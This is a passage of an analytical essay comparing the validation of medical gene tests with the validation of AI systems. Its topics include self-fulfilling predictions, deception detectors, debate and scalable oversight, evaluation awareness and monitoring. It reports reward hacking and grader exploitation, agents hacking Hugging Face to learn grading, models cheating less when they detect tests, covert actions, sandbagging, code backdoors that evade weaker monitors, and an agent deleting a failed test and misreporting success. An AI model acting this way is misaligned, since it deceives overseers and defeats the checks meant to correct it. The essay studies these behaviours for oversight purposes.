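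Some defenders of human review want doctors to have better conditions for it. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal by Davy van de Sande and colleagues, who say clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. These would help the thyroid specialist, who can look at the scan again. They would help a doctor with an Allix5 forecast much less, because the mammogram may show nothing a person can see.

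*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that physicians Parsons and Rodman believe people must stay accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because someone has to weigh a patient's circumstances and answer for the result. Doctors can do this without having to catch the software's mistakes. Patients also seem to want a doctor involved. In an international survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients thought a specialist needed to oversee AI used in endoscopy.

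Even when nobody can verify a score, an oncologist can check that the sample came from the right tumour and that the patient resembles those in the trials, and can ask for a repeat if a tumour that looks aggressive under the microscope gets a very low score. But no oncologist could have detected MammaPrint's drift from one patient's result. A legal expert interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compares relying on the doctor alone to sending every player in a football team except the goalkeeper off the field.

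### What both sides accept

Holm assumes that a predictor has passed its tests before anyone asks for an explanation, so neither view would let a doctor use an untested predictor just because its explanations sound convincing. Critics of post-hoc explanations accept that developers can use them to find faults. Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretable models but don't want to ban black boxes. Blackman and Veerapen, who think explanations are unnecessary, oppose letting black boxes make decisions on their own. Holm also grants that a good record can sometimes be enough, at least when the decision isn't one the patient should share in.

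An oncologist who uses Oncotype DX for a woman like those in TAILORx comes close to satisfying everyone, because a randomised trial supports the decision and the published formula shows how the score is calculated. If a neural network had passed the same trial, London would let the oncologist rely on it for such patients, but Holm would still want an explanation that the oncologist could share with them.

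## When can outcomes check an AI system whose answers people cannot verify?

London and Holm disagree about what a doctor needs besides a good trial, but both assume that someone can run the trial. Trials of multigene tests were possible because of several features of breast cancer and its treatment, some of which are missing in many uses of AI.

### Why outcomes could settle the matter for gene tests

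1. People can observe the outcome. A biopsy can confirm that a cancer has come back, and few people would dispute the result.
2. The outcome arrives in time to be useful. Relapses take years, but researchers could use stored tumours from finished trials.
3. Somebody records the outcome independently of the score. The women in NSABP B-14 had their treatment before Oncotype DX existed.
4. The same situation recurs in many similar cases. TAILORx alone enrolled more than 10,000 women who faced the same decision.
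5. The test stays locked, so the evidence is about the formula that patients actually get.
6. The test has one defined use. A trial of whether certain women need chemotherapy covers most of what anyone does with the score.
7. People can survive and correct its errors. A wrong score can cost a patient her life, but the harm is limited to the patients who got wrong scores, and the laboratory can fix the fault, as Agendia did after MammaPrint drifted.

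An AI developer can lock a model and can often pay for more test cases, but spending more won't make a disputed outcome clear or undo an irreversible mistake.

### Forecasts that come true or don't

Forecasting is the use of AI that most resembles a gene test. In ForecastBench, a public contest, AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Some questions are generated automatically from data series such as share prices, and others come from websites where people bet on or forecast events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On the questions from prediction websites, a system from Cassi AI became the first AI system to rank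 above the superforecasters' median forecast.

People can score the probabilities from Cassi's system without knowing how it arrives at them. Most of the other conditions hold too. There are hundreds of questions, they resolve clearly, and a new system gets a preliminary ranking after about ten days.

The comparison with people is less reliable than the scores. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem by scoring professionals and AI systems against each other in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance.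 In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

Forecasting systems are not locked, however. Cassi refined its system during 2026, so its record belongs to a series of related systems, and a customer will use the latest one. The record also covers only fairly common kinds of questions that resolve soon, so it is weak evidence about forecasts for 2050. Outcomes can hardly check forecasts of rare events. Suppose one system gives a 1% chance of a major nuclear accident this year and another gives 3%. If no accident happens, the first system will have given that outcome a 99% chance and the second 97%, so a year's evidence favours the first by a factor of only 1.02.

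A bad forecast does no damage in a contest, but it may do a lot if a government acts on it. However, the government can usually stop using a forecaster whose record turns out to be poor.

### When acting on a prediction makes it come true

Forecasts in a contest rarely affect the events they predict, but people in a hospital act on predictions, and their actions can make a worthless prediction look accurate.

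Suppose 100 patients have the same illness, each with a 30% chance of dying if treated and a 60% chance if not. A computer labels 50 of them "poor prognosis" at random. Doctors believe the label and withhold treatment from those 50 because they think it would be futile.

| | Died | Survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled "poor prognosis", not treated | 30 | 20 |
| Not labelled, treated | 15 | 35 |

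The label contains no information about the patients, but it now seems to double the risk of death. Its AUC is 0.65, compared with 0.63 for Epic's sepsis tool in Michigan. Anyone who checked the label against the hospital's records would conclude that it worked. If the doctors had ignored it and treated everyone, about 30 patients would have died instead of 45.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that an informative prediction can do the same kind of harm. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital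 therefore stops treating the patients who would have benefited, they die sooner than before, and the model separates the two groups even better than it did.

A good model can look less accurate once doctors act on it, as a gene test can when chemotherapy prevents the relapses it predicted. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this apparent drop in accuracy may sometimes explain disappointing results in practice, such as the sepsis tool's.

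They also prove a result for the simple case where doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient. A model is calibrated if 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the event, and likewise for every other risk it gives. If the model was calibrated before doctors used it and is still calibrated afterwards, it has done no good, because the doctors' decisions either stayed the same or changed only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect.

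Accuracy after deployment therefore can't show whether a model helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend choosing at random which doctors or clinics get the model, then comparing how all their patients fare. The big trials of multigene tests also measured how patients fared, but they randomised patients rather than doctors or clinics.

The same problem can arise outside medicine. If a trusted AI system forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The forecast then counts as a success in the system's record.

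### Advice and plans whose quality stays disputed

Suppose a government adopts an AI system's plan for reforming its schools. Ten years later exam results have risen, but the exams have changed and families have become richer, so nobody knows how much the plan contributed. Some parents think exam results were the wrong goal. The country has only one school system, so there are no similar cases to average over. By then the developer has replaced the model many times. People also used the system to draft contracts and fix software, but its success at those tasks is little evidence of how well it plans school reforms. The country would survive a bad reform, but the children taught under it could not repeat their schooling.

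Outcomes can check more modest advice. If a system advises thousands of shops on their prices, researchers can give half of the shops access at random and compare profits after a year. A large plan also usually contains forecasts that people can check, for example that class sizes will fall by a certain date. (All of them could come true and the plan could still be a bad one.)

When outcomes are missing, developers can instead train a system to get higher ratings from people or other AI models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to satisfy a weaker AI judge on mathematics problems with known answers. The judge did not see those answers and did not change during training. Its ratings kept rising, but the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. The model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge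 would accept, a form of reward hacking.

Kenton and colleagues could see the decline only because they had the correct answers. If they had been evaluating a plan for schools, they would have seen only the rise in ratings.

### Judging whether a system is honest or safe

Outcomes can reveal many ordinary safety faults. If a chatbot reveals private data or insults its users, people can notice, count the cases and retrain it. It is much harder to tell whether a system is deceiving the people who oversee it.

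Researchers would need to validate a deception detector on known examples of deception and honesty, just as they need patients who relapsed and patients who didn't to validate a gene test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't have such examples. The three authors worry most about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Researchers can easily record a false statement, but to tell whether it was strategic, they need to know what the system believed and what it was trying to do, and they have no agreed way to establish either.

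Developers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, but those answers may be a trained response that isn't aimed at changing what Alice believes. Another common experiment puts a model in a fictional situation that encourages lying, where it may just be playing a part. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts something the model said elsewhere may be a mistake rather than a lie.

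Smith and colleagues consider several ways around this, including training models to deceive and reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They expect these to help but not to be enough. They think written reasoning was a sound source of labels for the models of 2025 but may not remain one. Other researchers hope to detect honesty from a network's internal activity, but that also requires correctly labelled examples.

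The remaining conditions are no easier to meet. A system that waits for a good opportunity to act against its developers would have a clean record until it found one. Unlike a tumour, an AI system may be able to change its behaviour because it is being tested. Developers replace models within months, and each model does thousands of different jobs. Some of the failures that researchers fear, such as a system escaping its developers' control, might be impossible to correct, in which case the outcome would reveal the problem too late to help.

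### How much a clean record can prove

Even when people can recognise every failure, testing is a slow way to show that failures are very rare. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$

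So after 300 clean trials, the system might still fail once in 100 uses. To bound the failure rate at one in a million, testers need about three million clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound for $n$ trials rises to about $4.7/n$, and they need about 4.7 million trials.

Multigene tests never had to meet such a strict standard. The OPTIMA trial had to rule out a loss of more than 3 patients in 100. Much rarer failures matter for AI because one model can do so many tasks. A model that handles 100 million requests a day and fails once in a million would fail about 100 times a day. That is tolerable if the failures are spelling mistakes, but not if each one could kill many people.

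Computers can run three million trials, but somebody or something has to judge the results. At ten minutes each, that would take an expert about 250 working years. The judging also has to be reliable. If the judges notice only a share $d$ of the failures, a clean record gives a bound of

$p \lesssim \frac{3}{d \times n}$

so judges who miss nine failures in ten need 30 million trials instead of three million. If people cannot verify a system's answers, $d$ may be close to zero and nobody knows its value, so a clean record of any length may prove very little.

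The trials must also be independent and resemble later cases. Three million rewordings of the same 100 questions may provide little more evidence than 100 trials. The bound doesn't apply to kinds of requests missing from the tests, no matter how many trials were run.

### Answers that come with a certificate

For some tasks, an answer comes with a certificate, which is extra information that lets a simple, reliable procedure confirm that the answer is right. People can then trust the answer without waiting for outcomes or understanding the system that produced it.

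On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody could read that much, but by the next day the Lean community had certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checking programs had accepted the proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

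Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found a spate of bugs in proof-checking programs in 2026, partly because AI models had become good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove, although Breitner has not seen one do so unless told to. Breitner therefore wrote a checker that comes with a proof, based on standard set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. It was one of two such checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

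A proof that could be checked was available well before a full explanation of it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that independent checks found no errors, and is also using AI to write a version for human readers. The 22 November draft of that version is 265 pages long but relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't fully prove. Three days later, a team at Anthropic posted a Lean version of only about 76,000 lines, which also passed every check.

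People still have to make sure the computer has checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog's guide to such proofs, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. The obvious Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

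For the Riemann hypothesis this was a small worry, since experts had already vetted the statement in Lean's standard library. It can be a large one. A company called Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, but the definitions needed just to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. In October OpenAI released 290 theorems accompanied by Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had never claimed that it did.)

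A task allows a certificate if people can write down exactly what counts as a correct answer and a machine can check it with a reasonable amount of computation. Examples include mathematical proofs, factors of large numbers, timetables that must satisfy a list of rules, and software with a complete specification of its required behaviour. Ordinary software tests are weaker because they try only some of the possible inputs. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to hide a backdoor in a program so that it still passed its original tests but gave a wrong output for one chosen input. The strongest models did this undetected about half the time when the weakest models inspected the programs.

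Nobody can prove that a tumour will not return, because that depends on facts about the patient's body that no calculation can settle. Wise advice and honesty have no exact definition to check against. People can still sometimes prove part of what they need to know. For example, a proof could guarantee that an infusion pump's software never exceeds the maximum dose, but doctors would still need evidence from patients to set that maximum.

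### Helping people judge work beyond their skill

Many tasks have neither a certificate nor a timely outcome. Scalable oversight means trying to help people judge AI systems' work on such tasks, even when the systems are more capable than the people judging them. The help usually comes from other AI systems.

People may more often lack the time to check an AI system's answers than the ability to understand them. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people could often make sense of any single action by an AI system if they spent long enough on it, but that the systems take too many actions to check this way. For example, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes an AI model that reviews every change to OpenAI's internal code. Trębacz once thought one of its comments was wrong and needed an hour's work to discover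 that it was right. Over 80% of developers' reactions to the comments are positive, but reactions measure approval rather than accuracy, and some developers have started to treat a clean review as proof that the code is safe. The same model also writes the code, so it may have the same blind spots in both roles.

Researchers have done more experiments on debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI model decides which answer is right. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone will recognise it when the other system points it out.

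Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps non-experts correct their judgments. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

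Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but the percentages suggest that only about 92 people took part in this experiment, so a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Groups of judges with weighted votes did better, going from 45.8% to 65.3%. When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

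*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a reason for such differences. The researchers had one model solve programming and logic problems, a second copy of that model criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge it. Criticism helped in three of the five pairings of model and judge, mostly by making judges accept fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. The researchers say that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism may provide most of the benefit with less computation.

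Criticism can also limit reward hacking. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics training, the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, and it no longer fell afterwards. But in early runs the critic learned to win almost every time by writing very long criticisms, which swayed the judge. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words, which could also cut off a complicated but valid objection.

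Outside the laboratory, people mostly use one AI system at a time, which is closer to the single-adviser arrangement that didn't help in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines when a person can verify such a system's answer through a series of checks. Its guarantees depend on how often a check accepts a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake carrying it out. In a simplified version, suppose these rates are 30% and 10%. A false claim then passes each check at most 40% of the time and, if the checks are independent, passes all five of a series at most about 1% of the time. But the person would also make at least one mistake in five checks 41% of the time, so rejecting any claim that fails one check could throw out many true ones.

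Some researchers hope to oversee AI systems far beyond human ability through a chain in which people oversee a slightly stronger system, which then oversees a stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues estimated how often this would work in four simplified games when the strongest system was 400 points above the first overseer on the Elo scale. A chess player with that advantage would be expected to score about 10 points out of 11. The estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate and between 9% and 14% in the other three games, which involved spotting a secret enemy in a group, finding backdoors in code, and stopping a simulated AI system from escaping. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

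All of these experiments used questions with known answers or games with a clear winner, so researchers could tell when oversight had worked. This means they can also validate an oversight method by its outcomes. They could lock a debate procedure, run it on thousands of questions whose answers experts know and the judges don't, and measure how often the verdicts are right. Using it on questions that no expert can answer would still go beyond the validated cases, like using a gene test on patients the trials left out. Elasky and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings would hold even for tasks whose answers a computer cannot check.

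## What if the system under test can respond to the test?

In a trial, researchers don't tell the laboratory which patients relapsed, because a technician who knew might judge a borderline sample differently. The 21-gene formula needs no such precaution, because it turns the same readings into the same score whether the tumour came from a trial or an ordinary clinic.

An advanced AI model may be more like the technician. Developers train it to score well, so it can learn to do so in ways that have little to do with being useful or safe. It may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does in ordinary use.

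### When training rewards the score

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not want. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, can spread a hack quickly. Suppose a model attempts a hard programming problem many times. In 1% of attempts it uses a trick that always satisfies the automatic grader. The other 99% are honest attempts, of which 20% pass. If each round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to how often it passes, then

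$\frac{h_t}{1-h_t} = \frac{h_0}{1-h_0} \times \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^t$

where $h_t$ is the share of attempts that use the trick after $t$ rounds and $q$ is the pass rate of honest attempts. After four rounds, 86% of attempts use the trick. The measured pass rate has risen from 21% to 89%, while the share of attempts that really solve the problem has fallen from 20% to under 3%.

Real training also improves honest attempts, so the outcome is usually less extreme. In the formula, hard tasks are the most vulnerable because honest attempts at them rarely pass. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, the trick would still account for only about 1.5% of attempts after four rounds.

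In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 model hacked the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the rates may differ because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

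The best-known incident of 2026 was much more serious than a misleading score. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents in an evaluation gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the evaluation graded them.

Researchers can find flukes in a gene score by testing it on tumours from a second hospital. But if a model has learned a trick that makes the grader accept wrong answers, new programming problems won't reveal it when the same grader marks them, so someone has to examine how the model got its answers.

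Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The model's system card, the developer's report of its test results, describes an improved check that flagged 11 more answers reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions. The model still got eight of them right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

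Safety tests face the same pressure as skill tests. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, which measure whether a model behaves as they intend. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game these benchmarks.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

A machine can behave differently in a test without being intelligent. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. In that test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory at a fixed schedule of speeds. When the software detected signs of this, such as the position of the steering wheel, it switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen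 later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have caught this. The researchers could tell that something was wrong without reading the engine software.

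Volkswagen's engineers wrote their rule deliberately, but an AI model could acquire a similar one without anyone intending it. If training rewards good behaviour only in situations that look like tests, a model that behaves well only there gets as much reward as one that behaves well everywhere. This is the same underspecification as in the eye-disease models that D'Amour and colleagues studied.

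### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Later research found that larger models are better at this, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

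A model's internal activity can indicate that a prompt is a test even when its output doesn't mention this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on each of six models. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activity. In every model, the probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7. The information is therefore present, as the hospital's identity is in networks that read tumour slides, but this result doesn't show that the models use it.

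Anthropic's recent measurements try to capture use as well. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2:

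| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The card, cheema complains, gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Changed behaviour would presumably include refusing a dangerous request because the model suspected a test, and it might also include changing a harmless detail. The safety question is what the model that refused would have done with a real user.

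### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Claude Fable 5.2 is the general-use version of one of Anthropic's most capable models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports how it behaved in a honeypot, a test that offers a tempting chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an extra line at the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

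Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across peralice's whole set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on a task from an ordinary benchmark with exploitable flaws, and peralice concluded that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. Much of Fable 5.2's improvement may therefore be limited to honeypots. Peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

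Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect when they trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, which are actions it hides from the people overseeing it. In their tests, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed those remarks and rarer when they inserted them. The rate may therefore have fallen partly because the model got better at recognizing tests.

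Anthropic has tried suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes its finding that this made the model modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, with limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or that checking whether it is being tested may be part of how it detects misuse, in which case it would make the same check with real users. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be very hard to find out which explanation is right. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports a similar pattern in that model, but even with its awareness suppressed, it misbehaved less than two earlier models did without suppression.

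Other studies have found little effect. Anthropic describes the effects in Claude Opus 4.8 as modest, though worth watching. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about a test had at most small effects on the answers of models with publicly available weights. It also cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that the size and direction of the effect vary from model to model. So knowing how often a model recognizes a test isn't enough to decide how far to discount a good result.

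It can sometimes set a limit, though. Suppose recognition changes a model's behaviour in a share $a$ of test runs. If the failure rate is $f$ in those runs and $g$ in the rest, the observed rate is

$r = a f + (1-a) g \quad\Rightarrow\quad g \le \frac{r}{1-a}$

If an audit finds failures in 2% of runs and $a$ is 43%, the failure rate when the model doesn't recognise the test is at most about 3.5%, even if it never fails when it does. If $a$ is 95%, the limit is 40%, and the audit has established very little. These limits rest on two assumptions that may both be wrong: that the readings catch every case of recognition, and that the remaining tests resemble real use.

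### How far this weakens present assurances

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It argues that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the rated risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

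METR agreed in October that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. (Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.)

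A developer has to show again for each stronger model that it couldn't do much harm, whereas TAILORx's result will remain true of the women it studied. A model might also do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging is hard to keep up for skills that customers use every day, because the model would do visibly better in ordinary use than in the test. It would be easier for skills that customers seldom need.

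*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator who considered its test results unreliable and declined to assess a leading model's alignment, because the model so often stated that it was being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 also has significant rates of awareness that it doesn't always put into words, so evaluators may not get the same warning.

### Failed tests, real use and monitoring

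Tests still find serious faults. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it was more prone to deception than earlier models.

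Whatever Astra could recognise, it did not pass. Where awareness has a clear effect, it mostly makes models look better than they are, so a bad result deserves more belief than a good one. (There are exceptions, since a model in an artificial scenario may just be playing a part, as Smith and colleagues point out.)

The same asymmetry affects what happens after a failure. Suppose 80% of the models a developer trains have a serious fault, and its tests catch 90% of those and pass every sound model. If the developer trains new models until one passes and then releases it, that model has a 29% chance of being faulty, because 8 faulty models pass for every 20 sound ones. If the developer also uses the test results to guide training, the tests may catch fewer faults the next time.

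Records of real use avoid much of the difficulty, because there is no test for the system to recognise. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents, some from a public collection and some from work at the research organisation Transluce. The agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a software test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set of tests.

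Developers can use such records before release too, by having a new model continue old conversations with real users. This works best for short exchanges. If the model has to run programs or send messages, the developer must simulate the replies, and the simulation may look artificial. Ordinary sessions also rarely give a model the chance to do catastrophic harm, so they provide little evidence about what it would do with that chance.

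Monitoring after release can stop some of the harm that tests failed to predict. According to URIBurner, monitors caught more than 80% of attempts in the artificial scenarios in METR's early 2026 report. If a monitor had an independent 80% chance of catching each attempt, it would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time. But the attempts are not independent if a model has found something the monitor always misses. Monitoring also helps only if people can intervene before the damage becomes irreversible.

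### What would show that the problem is small

A developer could run the same tasks with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, and treat the comparison as a non-inferiority trial, setting a limit on how much worse the model may behave without the signs. If the true failure rate is 1% in both versions, about 1,200 runs of each would rule out a rise of one percentage point about four times in five. Doing those runs is far easier than recruiting thousands of patients. The hard part is writing a version that the model doesn't recognise as a test even with the signs removed.

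Developers could avoid this problem by comparing tests with real use, as the researchers in West Virginia did. If a model misreports its success in 2% of test sessions and 2% of customers' sessions on similar work, recognising tests probably makes little difference to that behaviour. The same people or software would need to judge both sets of sessions, without being told which was which.

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the method could have found one. Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) built a suitable check by training a model to write programs with type hints when it recognised a test. Type hints are harmless notes on what kind of data each part of a program handles. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. If a method misses a difference that was deliberately trained into a model, it provides little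 reassurance about models without such training.

The developer should also keep some tests entirely out of training and repeat the comparison for every new version. Fable 5.2 came out four days after peralice published evidence that models often keep cheating even when it is obvious they are being tested.

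## Can looking inside a model supply what outcomes cannot?

An AI model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can have the same test record as one that always behaves well. But the two must differ internally, and anyone with a network's weights can record every number it computes. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers mean. Its tools also need validation, and this raises some of the same difficulties that cancer researchers had with gene scores.

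### How a probe resembles a gene score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. In Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, each list has 8,192 numbers. A probe combines the numbers in such a list into one score, much as a multigene test combines gene readings.

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, built a deception probe on this model. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the method, which goes roughly like this:

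1. Place simple factual statements after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to deceive, and cut off the last five words of each statement.
2. Run the model on these texts and record the activations at one layer for the last five tokens.
3. Use regression to find the weights that best separate the "honest" activations from the "deceptive" ones.
4. Set the cutoff so that only 1% of ordinary, harmless answers score above it.
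5. Lock the probe and use it to score answers in new situations.

The score is a weighted sum,

$s = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_{8192} h_{8192} + b$

where the $h$ values are activations, the $w$ values are weights and $b$ is a constant. Apart from its floors, the 21-gene formula has the same form. In both cases the weights come from fitting known examples, and nobody has to know why any one input helps.

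Apollo's researchers tested the probe on situations unlike its training examples. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), these included a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming in safety tests. The researchers reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the cutoff, and correcting it lowered the share caught to 73.2%.

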